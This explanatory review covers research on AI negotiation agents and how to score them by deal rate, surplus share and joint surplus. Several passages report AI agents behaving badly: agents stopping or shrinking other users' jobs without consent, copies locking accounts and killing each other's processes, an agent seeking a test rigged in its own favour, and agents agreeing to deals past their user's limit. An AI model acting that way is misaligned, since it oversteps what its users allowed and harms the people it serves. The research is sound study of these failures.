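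The two players' payoffs add up to (1 + *λ*)(*X* + *Y*). At *λ* = −1 this sum is zero for every division, so no division creates a joint surplus. Failing to agree also gives each player zero, so a rational player will refuse any division that gives it less than the other player. The two can therefore agree only on an exact tie, and none of the sixteen divisions of these objects is a tie. Liao and colleagues cite a similar result from economic theory, that talk is useless between fully rational players in a game of this kind.

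### Self-play under each payoff

Liao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the most capable model that OpenAI then let the public fine-tune (train further). Two copies played 500 games against each other. As in the 2017 game, the players scored nothing unless the claims they privately submitted at the end were compatible. The researchers kept the dialogues in which a player scored above average and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this up to ten times, separately for each payoff. In the main experiments, they gave the model no human dialogues.

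People on Mechanical Turk then played 1,175 games with the models. Unlike the workers in 2017, they earned money for every point, so walking away from a mediocre deal cost them money.

| Payoff | Counterpart | Score before training | Score after | Deal rate before | Deal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-cooperative | Copy of the model | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-cooperative | People | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
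| Cooperative | Copy of the model | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The cooperative scores are higher partly because they count both players' points. In self-play, the best possible average is 15 in the cooperative game and 7.5 in the semi-cooperative one. In cooperative games with people, the score peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. The later deal rates are from the end of training.

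Almost all of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. The untrained model often invented objects, lost track of its own values or submitted claims that didn't fit. In semi-cooperative self-play, dividing the average score by the deal rate gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. In semi-cooperative games with people, scores rose over the rounds of training (correlation 0.29), but the trend disappeared (−0.04) when the researchers excluded games without a deal. Fine-tuning the model to imitate 300 successful human games had much the same effect, raising its score against people from 0.7 to 4.8. Self-play on top of that added at most another 0.9.

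Training also reduced the share of inconsistent messages, from 27% to 6% in the semi-cooperative game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception Lewis and colleagues reported. But their count of inconsistent messages includes impossible proposals and proposals that break an agreement as well as false statements about values, so the fall may be due more to fewer mistakes than to greater honesty.

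Under strict competition, self-play failed. So few games produced a positive score that the researchers also had to train on games that ended in a tie. The model learned to submit the objects its opponent should receive instead of those it should receive itself. When both copies made this mistake, their claims were still compatible, so the deal rate in self-play rose. The model did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal. Those games failed because the model submitted the wrong player's objects, not because a competitive payoff had made it stubborn.

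### Misunderstanding or refusal

When goals are shared, neither player has a reason to refuse a good division, so a failed game must have another cause, such as a misunderstanding, a broken rule or a miscalculation. If the same two players do well with shared goals but badly when each plays for its own points, the conflict between their goals is the likely cause.

By this reasoning, the trained model still had a serious communication problem. After ten rounds, 36% of its cooperative games with people ended without a deal, although nobody could gain by holding out. This was partly because cooperative training had made the dialogues much longer, often with exact lists of values, and people sometimes didn't read the messages to the end.

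Subtracting the failure rate in the cooperative game from the rate in the semi-cooperative game does not isolate unwillingness to concede. The trained models reached fewer deals with people in the cooperative game, so the difference would be negative. Changing the payoff also changes how much the players say and how much they help each other. The untrained model closed 32.7% of cooperative games with people but 13.3% of semi-cooperative ones, and Liao and colleagues observed that people with a shared goal steered it by suggesting what to propose. A cleaner comparison would test one fixed model under both payoffs, with a counterpart whose helpfulness doesn't change.

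### Tasks with nothing to concede

In an older line of research, the speakers shared the same goal. He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, gave two people separate lists of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school, employer and hobby. One friend was on both lists, and the pair succeeded if both picked that friend. The researchers collected 11,157 dialogues.

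A buyer who reveals the most they would pay in a price negotiation will probably end up paying it. In the mutual-friend game, revealing information is safe, and the skill is in choosing facts that narrow the search quickly. The success rate hardly measured this skill. A program with hand-written rules found the friend 88% of the time when working with people, about as often as the researchers' neural network (87%) or another person (89%). But when each program played with a copy of itself, the rule-based one mentioned an average of 9.9 names, schools and other details, compared with 5.2 for the network and 6.1 for pairs of people. The rule-based program's human partners complained that it wasn't listening. They rated its cooperation at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the network, while people who only read the transcripts gave both programs 3.9.

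Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, replaced success or failure with a graded score. All the players in a game share one payoff, which depends on how close their final decision comes to the best available. They designed three tasks:

- Two players match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each sees about 40% of the suitability scores, multiplied by a secret constant, so they can't simply swap numbers and have to say things like "much better".
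- An assistant with a database of sights plans an itinerary for a user with a budget and preferences.
- An assistant finds flights for two users who can talk only to the assistant and want to arrive at about the same time.

Pairs of people averaged about 90% of the maximum score on the first two tasks and nearly 100% on the flight task. When GPT-3 played the assistant, scores were lower and conversations were longer. It asked vague questions, invented flights and sometimes made a proposal after consulting only one of the users.

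To find out why GPT-3 lost points, Lin and colleagues gave it entire human conversations with only the final proposal missing. It still did much worse than people on the itineraries and failed at matching reviewers to papers. The people had already done the talking, so the remaining gap came mainly from working out the best choice. When the payoff is shared, refusal to cooperate can't explain a low score, but separating poor communication from poor calculation takes a further test like this one. Haggling over one price rarely exposes poor calculation, because the arithmetic is so easy.

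These scores don't show how current models perform, but researchers still use the same kinds of task. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a single agent that serves several users, much as the flight assistant does. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score on their benchmark, *Muses-Bench*, at 85.6%, but no model exceeded 64.8% at arranging meetings.

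Larger groups with a shared goal can fail even when every member is capable. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models tested only 17% to 36%. Because the agents had no competing interests, the gap between the groups and the single agent is almost entirely due to how the groups shared and weighed information.

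*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar breakdowns in teams of 3 to 20 agents in a simulated fantasy world. The best of the four models tested completed 52.0% of the tasks, but the four, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest models of 2026.

### Reasons, satisfaction and goodwill

Many dialogues in Deal or No Deal are little more than an exchange of offers. In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the objects, since nobody has a particular reason to want a hat or a ball. They asked people to play neighbours at a campsite who divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player had a private order of priority, with packages worth 5, 4 or 3 points, and prepared reasons for it, such as a long hike or a cold night. Walking away was worth 5 points, so a player's surplus is the score minus 5.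 The researchers collected 1,030 dialogues.

In one of them, the first camper ranks water highest, then food, then firewood. The second ranks food highest, then firewood, then water. The second camper says they like big fires, and the first replies that their group doesn't care much for fires and would rather have water. The second then says that water is "a little important to us too" and asks for food in return for giving it up. This is true, since water is worth 3 points a package to them, but it is their lowest priority. The first camper refuses to give up all the food because it keeps up the group's morale. They settle on three water and one food for the first camper, worth 19 points, and three firewood and two food for the second, worth 22. The combined 41 points are one short of the maximum, which would have left the first camper with only 15.

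Players can't make this kind of discovery in a price negotiation. Besides points, CaSiNo records how satisfied each player was with the result and how much they liked the other person, both rated on five-point scales after the negotiation. Some players who scored badly were still satisfied because they found their partner's reasons convincing. Chawla and colleagues argue that this can count as a success, particularly if the two will negotiate again.

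The researchers also labelled the messages in 396 dialogues with nine strategies, including small talk, asking about preferences, appeals to fairness and playing down the other side's needs. The labels let researchers relate what people say to both the points they score and their partner's goodwill. Three annotators agreed well on most labels but poorly on empathy and attempts to coordinate, two of the more cooperative strategies, so the researchers left those two out of their analysis.

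### Mixed motives with unfamiliar partners

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference tested whether agents could find mutual gains in situations their designers hadn't seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five simulated settings: haggling, choosing a pub with friends, a labour dispute, the formation of a state and a reality show. Contestants supplied only the code around the language model, such as its memory and instructions, so nobody could win by using a stronger model.

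The organisers varied the mix of agents as well as the setting. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, which tested whether they would keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade a group or enforce a norm. These agents date from 2024, but the result is a reason not to treat a negotiation score as a measure of cooperation in general.

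### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways for a group of people to delegate to AI agents. They can send all their requests to a single agent, called a coordinator, or each person can have a separate agent on a team. The 77 scenarios cover four environments: researchers sharing a budget of AI tokens, programmers whose changes must pass through a queue before a release, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends making a joint order or booking. All but the three queue scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that a current model could handle on its own.

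The table shows the results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. The figures are shares of the best achievable value, except at the clinic, where they are the share of urgent patients seen on time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment.

| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
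| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the joint orders and bookings, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Teams of GPT-5.6 models also honoured these requests less often than their coordinators did.

Although the users' wishes partly conflict, the records mostly show problems other than agents refusing to give way. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request 94% to 99% of the time, but the message had entered its context (the text it was working from) in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without the block.

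In the clinic scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, the Opus 5 agent responsible had all the relevant facts for 57% of the patients it failed. Many of its failures came from booking a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment, which is closer to excessive deference than to stubbornness. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate to 95.3%. Opus 5 teams that could share only the calendar and patient notes did better than teams that could also send messages (81.0% versus 69.5%).

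Under the token budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four members to sixteen. Claude teams of four and eight outscored the coordinator once they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them, so the group's score can reward behaviour that users would object to.

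A team differs from a coordinator both in having conflicting goals and in dividing the information among its agents. The gap between their scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of conflicting goals alone. To isolate that effect, researchers could keep the separate agents and their private information but instruct them all to maximise the group's total, which would amount to setting *λ* to 1.

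Communication still matters when the goals can't all be met. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They took each other's interference for sabotage and retaliated by locking accounts and killing each other's processes. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. The truces came once the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted. In several Mythos 5 runs they agreed to let a speed contest decide, and in one the agent assigned to Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.

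## What deal rates, shares of value and joint value measure

To score a negotiation, researchers must first establish whether the parties agreed and on what terms. They take this from the conversation, from a form each party fills in afterwards, or from binding offers that agents submit through a separate command. The choice of source affects which mistakes lower the score.

### Reading the deal from the record

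In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had agents signal acceptance in a fixed field, then used GPT-4o-mini to find the agreed quantity and payment in the conversation. To check the results, they had a model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reread 300 of the negotiations. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal. Of the 276 deals, they disagreed about the payment in one, where an agent had quoted a price per unit instead of a total. The terms were fairly easy to find because the agents made formal offers alongside their messages, and they are harder to find in ordinary haggling.

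Final forms, as in Deal or No Deal, need no interpretation but penalise clerical errors. The binding commands that Bergemann and colleagues used also need no interpretation, and they record the exact price of every offer, so the researchers can measure an agent's opening price and how fast it conceded. An agent can attach extras to an offer, but only the price affects the payoff.

### What raises each measure

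Researchers can calculate several measures from the terms. An agent can improve its result on any one of these measures without negotiating well.

| Measure | Definition | An easy way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | Agreements divided by negotiations | Accept every offer, even at a loss |
| Surplus share | One party's part of the joint surplus, averaged over completed deals | Walk away unless the terms are excellent |
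| Mean surplus | One party's average surplus, counting no deal as zero | Do well on a few expensive items |
| Joint surplus | Both parties' surplus added together, often as a percentage of the maximum | Reveal one's limit, or concede at once |
| Pareto efficiency | Fraction of deals that are Pareto optimal | Demand everything, or give everything away |
| Violation rate (lower is better) | Fraction of negotiations in which an agent accepts terms worse than its reservation value | Refuse every offer |

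When the parties negotiate only over price, every price in the zone of possible agreement is Pareto optimal, so Pareto efficiency can distinguish between deals only when there are several issues.

Deal rate and surplus share are best read together. If a failed negotiation counts as a share of zero, then

mean share over all negotiations = deal rate × mean share in completed deals

Suppose one agent reaches a deal in every negotiation and gets half the surplus each time. Another reaches a deal in 62.5% of its negotiations and gets 80% of the surplus in each deal. Both have a mean share of 0.50, since 1 × 0.50 = 0.625 × 0.80. If the same amount is at stake in every negotiation, their users earn the same on average. But the first agent's counterparts also average 0.50, while the second agent's average only 0.125, and its failed negotiations lose 37.5% of the joint surplus.

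A user who negotiates thousands of small contracts may not care which agent they have. Someone selling their only house probably would, because there is a large risk that the second agent won't sell it.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that gives these two agents different scores. If *x* is one side's share, a deal scores 4*x*(1 − *x*), and no deal scores zero. An equal split scores 1 and an 80–20 split scores 0.64, so the first agent averages 1 and the second 0.40. The measure scores equal splits highest, but a user who wants the best price may prefer an unequal split in their favor.

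### A tournament of 15,000 negotiations

In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published the results of a tournament among five models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, drawn from Craigslist advertisements and Amazon price histories. A zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) existed for 400 of the listings. The seller posted a price first, and the parties then had up to ten rounds to negotiate.

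The table covers the listings with a ZOPA. "Score" is the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share in completed deals. The two deal rates marked "about" are calculated from the score and the surplus share.

| Model | Buyer: deal rate | Buyer: share | Buyer: score | Seller: deal rate | Seller: share | Seller: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 46.3% | 95.6% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
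| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 43.4% | 91.7% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | 35.1% | 33.1% | about 92% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 32.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

In both roles, the deal rates are so close together that ranking the models by share alone gives the same order as ranking them by score. Deal rates are also near their maximum in TERMS-Bench and PrefBench, two tests with simulated counterparts.

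An agent's share of the surplus depends heavily on whether it is the buyer or the seller, and most sellers got more than half. When o3 negotiated with a copy of itself, the seller got 67.7%. A buyer that gets 45% may therefore have bargained better than a seller that gets 55%.

o3 had the highest share and the highest deal rate in both roles, even though an agent that demands more might be expected to close fewer deals. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its own cost on average, while the others opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. For an item that costs the seller $100, o3 would open at $304 and come down to about $192 after one concession, which is still close to the other models' opening prices. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had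 both the lowest share and the lowest deal rate.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling as price discrimination, charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. A seller that starts high and lowers its price in steps can stop at a different price for each buyer. As a seller, o3 got 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 20 percentage points more than against a copy of itself.

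The evidence for this strategy is a correlation across five models, which also differ in many other ways. The prompt advised all of them to open aggressively, so the tournament doesn't show what they would do without that advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a counterexample, conceded least as a seller, got the second-highest share and closed the fewest deals. When the same researchers trained smaller models, the first stage raised shares and lowered deal rates, and the second did the reverse.

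Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Aggression had a drawback here too. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they closed a deal, but they reached an impasse more often. The two findings are compatible if agents lose deals by refusing to concede, since o3 opened high but then conceded a lot.

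### Negotiations that should fail

The other 200 listings in the tournament had an empty ZOPA, so any deal left at least one party worse off than no deal. Without such cases, a test can't distinguish an agent that recognises good deals from one that closes every deal. The two kinds of listing also need separate deal rates, because over all 600 listings a perfect pair of agents would reach a deal on only 66.7%, while a pair that always agreed would reach 100%.

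Violations were rare, but their rate depended on the counterpart. As a seller in listings with an empty ZOPA, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 2.3% of negotiations on average, but in 11.5% of those with o3 as the buyer. o3 almost never broke its own limit. A violation rate measured against a mild counterpart could therefore greatly understate the rate against a tougher one.

The results also depend on the instructions. In early trials for *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Gemini 1.0 Ultra sometimes treated its minimum price as a target, so Deng and colleagues added repeated reminders that the limit was absolute. Even then, the agents made a deal in about 5% of negotiations in which the seller's limit was higher than the buyer's. The highest rate was 40%, for a buyer with a limit of $1,800 and a seller with a limit of $1,900. Agents sometimes justified these deals by noting that the price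 was close to their limit. When an agent acts for a person, the price can be much further from what the person wanted. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

In all of these cases the agent knew its limit as a single number. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game (July 2026), a buyer has to use the quantity, the payment and uncertain demand to work out whether a contract is profitable, so the violation rate is partly a test of arithmetic. At least one party accepted an expected loss in 36.2% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. These were the only two of the nine models that don't reason before answering. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier of models and zero for the three flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max).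 Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers (5.1% versus 1.4%), probably because a seller only has to compare the payment with a known cost.

### Wide and narrow zones

An average over many negotiations can also mislead when the amounts at stake differ. Suppose two agents each negotiate once over a joint surplus of $10 and once over $1,000. The first gets 80% of the small surplus and 40% of the large one. The second gets 40% and 60%. The first agent has the higher average share (60% versus 50%), but it earns $408 in total while the second earns $604. Averaging dollars has the opposite problem, because the small negotiation barely affects the result.

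Agreement is also easier when the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) is wide. If a buyer will pay up to $200 for something that costs the seller $50, they can make large mistakes and still agree. If the buyer's limit is $55, the talks may fail as soon as either side refuses to move. Bergemann and colleagues therefore divided the listings into fifths by reservation value. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, where ZOPAs tended to be wider. Its deal rate ranged from 80% to 90%. For o3, the share stayed between 44% and 50%, and the deal rate between 97% and 99%. The two models' scores would have been closer in a test with mostly expensive items and generous limits.

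### How much joint surplus rational bargainers can realise

Joint surplus seems the least controversial of these measures, because a higher total can make both sides better off. But the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits how much of that surplus rational, self-interested parties can realise when their values are private.

In the theorem, a seller's reservation value *s* and a buyer's reservation value *b* are drawn independently from continuous distributions. Both parties know the distributions, but each sees only its own value. As *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) notes, the ranges of the distributions must overlap. If *s* never exceeded $50 and *b* never fell below $60, a fixed price of $55 would produce every worthwhile trade. Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee a trade every time *b* exceeds *s* while also making honesty each party's best response when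 the other is honest, leaving neither party with an expected loss, and using no outside money.

The theorem covers haggling as well as formal mechanisms, because a mediator who knew two strategic players' strategies could ask for their values and reach the same outcome on their behalf, and the players would have no reason to lie.

In the standard example, the buyer's value *b* and the seller's cost *s* are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a trade creates a joint surplus of *d* = *b* − *s*. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that any workable procedure must meet. A buyer is tempted to understate its value and a seller to overstate its cost, so the procedure has to leave each of them enough surplus to make honesty worthwhile. In the formula, this is 1 − *b* per trade for the buyer and *s* for the seller, or 1 − *d*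 in total. With no subsidy, the surplus from the trades has to cover this amount, so *d* must be at least 1 − *d* when averaged over the trades that take place. The average surplus per trade must therefore be at least 1/2.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average surplus per trade would be only 1/3, so some trades must be excluded. Excluding those with the smallest surplus raises the average while losing the least total surplus. If only trades with a surplus of at least *t* go ahead, the average is (1 + 2*t*)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when *t* = 1/4. The best achievable procedure therefore allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. With values between $0 and $100, that minimum is $25, so a buyer who would pay $60 and a seller who would accept $40 would not trade.

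Such a trade is possible in 9/32 of all pairings and produces an average surplus of 1/2, so the expected joint surplus is 9/64. Trading whenever *b* exceeds *s* would produce an expected surplus of 1/6. The best procedure therefore achieves 27/32 of the possible surplus, or about 84%, although it makes only 56% of the worthwhile trades.

Two agents that told each other their limits and split the difference would realise 100% of the available joint value. An average above 84% in this setting can therefore be a sign that the agents were open or generous, and isn't evidence that they bargained well. A society might prefer such agents, but a user might not want one that reveals its limit to a tougher counterpart.

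The 84% figure holds only when values are evenly spread and players care only about their own expected surplus and correctly anticipate each other's strategies. It is an average over many negotiations, so a single pair can exceed it by luck. The bound changes with the distribution of values. Liu and colleagues proved in June 2026 that the best procedure always realises at least half of the possible surplus, and that for some distributions it can do no better.

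Deng and colleagues compared their Gemini agents with a theoretical maximum of about 74%. That figure comes from particularly unfavourable distributions, and the maximum for evenly spread values is higher, at 84%. In their experiment, each side had ten equally likely values, from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100. For these values, the condition in Liu and colleagues requires an average surplus of at least $450 per completed trade. The best procedure would drop every trade worth $100 and three in ten of those worth $200, and would realise about 92% of the possible surplus. The Gemini agents realised 92.7%, only slightly above this bound.

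But they got there in a different way. The best procedure would make about 75% of the worthwhile trades and lose only small ones. Gemini made 91.8% of them, including many small trades that hard bargainers would have lost. Its failures were spread fairly evenly over small and large gaps, so it also lost some large trades that hard bargainers would have made. The comparison is imperfect because nobody told the agents how the values were distributed.

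Private information may not be the main reason agents lose joint surplus, because telling them each other's exact values sometimes makes them lose more. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with ten models. In one game, two copies of a model traded two kinds of resources, and each knew either how the other ranked the resources or exactly what they were worth to the other. With exact values, the realised surplus rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 but fell from 97.7% to 90.8% for GPT-6 Sol. Alongside this drop, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased the proposer's own gain but reduced the total. Surplus fell further in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values instead of just their order, Grok 4.7 realised 62.1% of the maximum, down from 97.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 realised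 64.1%, down from 94.6%, because the sellers asked for more than the buyers offered.

Erdogan and colleagues also scored the best acceptable offer that either side made in each trading negotiation, whether or not it became the deal. A low score means the agents never found a good trade. A high score with a low realised surplus means they found one but failed to agree on it. Joint surplus alone doesn't distinguish these two failures.

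### When delay has a price

Under the measures so far, a deal in the tenth round scores the same as one in the first, even though delay can greatly reduce its value. In Liang and Xu's game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and both know how much each loses by waiting. A deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value with a discount factor of 0.9, but 16% with a factor of 0.4.

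Besides cutting the overall figure from 95.4% to 66.2%, discounting erased the advantage of stronger models:

| Models | Rounds | Surplus realised | Surplus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Theoretical optimum | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both realised 98.7% before discounting. After discounting, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 79.3%, the highest of the nine models, and Qwen3-Max had 50.8%, the lowest.

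Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers. Sellers didn't know the demand, so they proposed about 60 units on average, which was midway between the two cases and wrong for both. The optimal strategy is to open with a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low.

The agents knew that delay reduced the value of a deal, so their slowness was a mistake within the game. But in practice a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test. A firm that needs a contract by next week would learn more from the undiscounted figure.

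Even without discounting, the deal rate does not capture most of the surplus that the agents failed to realise. Failed deals account for only 24% of it. Another 12% comes from deals that lost money for one side, and the remaining 63% from sound deals with poorly chosen terms, such as the wrong quantity.

### Payoffs that appear after the deal

In all of these games, the payoff follows directly from the agreed terms, but real agreements also have to be carried out. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of each other's trade over five years. A program first checks whether the agreed terms are valid, then works out how much trade takes place and updates an index of each country's economic health. The index combines growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and progress towards supply targets.

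An agreement can fail at either step. Two countries may agree on "market access" in terms too vague for the program to apply, or on a trade route that doesn't exist. A valid agreement may still deliver little if the exporter has promised more than it can produce, because the simulation then rations the goods among its customers. Deals also affect outsiders. If a country grants one supplier 30% of its market, the others have to share the remaining 70%.

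The study compared five agents, of which the three that used a language model all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Final index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Prompted model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Prompted model with memory | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also plans and learns from results | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals once countries carry them out. The table supports this only in part, since both columns rank the five agents in the same order. Comparing 75% with 57.1 shows little, because the figures are in different units and even random choices earn 38.4 on the index. The differences between agents are better evidence. Going from hand-written rules to a prompted model adds 40 points to the agreement rate and 10.2 to the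 index, while going from the model with memory to TACTIC adds only 5 points to the agreement rate but 8.6 to the index. The index gains also depend on the index's weights, which the researchers chose.

A second experiment tested whether agents can learn from what happens after a deal. Over 20 consecutive simulations, TACTIC's index rose from 58.2 to 73.2 when it could draw on the outcomes of its earlier agreements. A version that started afresh each time began at almost the same level and reached 65.2.

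## How the counterpart and the setup affect a ranking

A deal rate or a surplus share describes a pair of agents. To rank individual agents, researchers have to work out how much of a result comes from the agent, how much from its counterpart, and how much from the roles and rules of the game.

An invented game illustrates the difficulty. Three agents play in pairs, and each pair divides 10 points. Tough demands 8 and never accepts less. Flexible prefers an even split but will accept 2. Fair accepts only an even split. Each row of the table gives one agent's score against each counterpart, including a copy of itself.

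| Agent | Against Tough | Against Flexible | Against Fair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Flexible | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Fair | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |

Flexible has the highest average, although it loses 8–2 to Tough. If the pool contained three copies of Flexible instead of one, Tough would average 4.8, Flexible 4.4 and Fair 4.0. Tough would go from last place to first without any agent behaving differently.

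### Negotiator, partner and pairing

Psychologists have the same problem with people. Their usual solution, the social relations model, splits each result into parts:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ + *r*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is what negotiator *i* gets from partner *j*, and *m* is the overall average. The actor effect *a*ᵢ is how much better or worse than average *i* does across all partners. The partner effect *p*ⱼ is how much better or worse than average negotiators do when paired with *j*. The relationship effect *r*ᵢⱼ is the part of the result specific to that pairing.

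In the invented game, the overall average score is 3.3. Tough's actor effect is −0.7, and Flexible's partner effect is +2.7 because everyone does well against it. These add up to 5.3, but Tough gets 8 from Flexible, and the remaining 2.7 is the relationship effect. Across all nine pairings, the agent's identity accounts for only 4% of the variance in scores, while the partner accounts for 63% and the specific pairing for 33%.

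In 2008, Elfenbein and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in people's negotiation results came from the negotiator, the partner and the particular pairing. They returned to the question in a 2018 study of twins. Separating these effects requires each person to negotiate with several partners. *ARRMA*, a paper on the statistics of behaviour in pairs, points out that researchers can't estimate the three effects if two people respond only to each other.

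The relationship effect is easier to separate from luck with language models than with people. Two people who negotiate again remember the last time, which changes the second negotiation. A researcher can run the same pair of models hundreds of times because a model can start afresh each time.

### Choosing the counterpart

Most tests use one of four kinds of counterpart, and each suits a different purpose.

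| Counterpart | What the results can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model (self-play) | Deal rate and joint surplus | The two copies' shares always average 50%, so they can't show who bargains better |
| Other models (cross-play) | Who gets the larger share | The ranking depends on which models are in the pool |
| One fixed opponent | How agents compare at the same difficulty | An agent can do well through habits that suit only that opponent |
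| People | How an agent does with people | Samples are small, and results depend on how people are paid and prepared |

The 2017 agents that beat a fixed program and then lost deals with people are an example of the third weakness. Self-play and cross-play can also give nearly opposite results. In PieArena, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating a job offer created 80.0% of the possible joint surplus, which put the model eleventh out of 13. In a similar job negotiation against other models, it ranked first by the share of the surplus it claimed.

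### PieArena

Zhu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from negotiation courses for MBA students at an elite American business school. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each has a private payoff function and a private BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The researchers started with 326 chat models and removed those that failed basic checks. One check was a sale in which no deal could satisfy both sides, because the buyer wanted full freedom over a site and the seller insisted on preserving its current use. To pass, a model had to walk away every time.

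The remaining 13 models played three scenarios against each other:

- **Service Quote.** A homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job.
- **Hire Talent.** A recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms.
- **IP License.** An inventor licenses an invention that needs regulatory approval. The inventor is optimistic about approval and the firm is not, so both gain from a smaller payment now and a larger bonus if approval comes.

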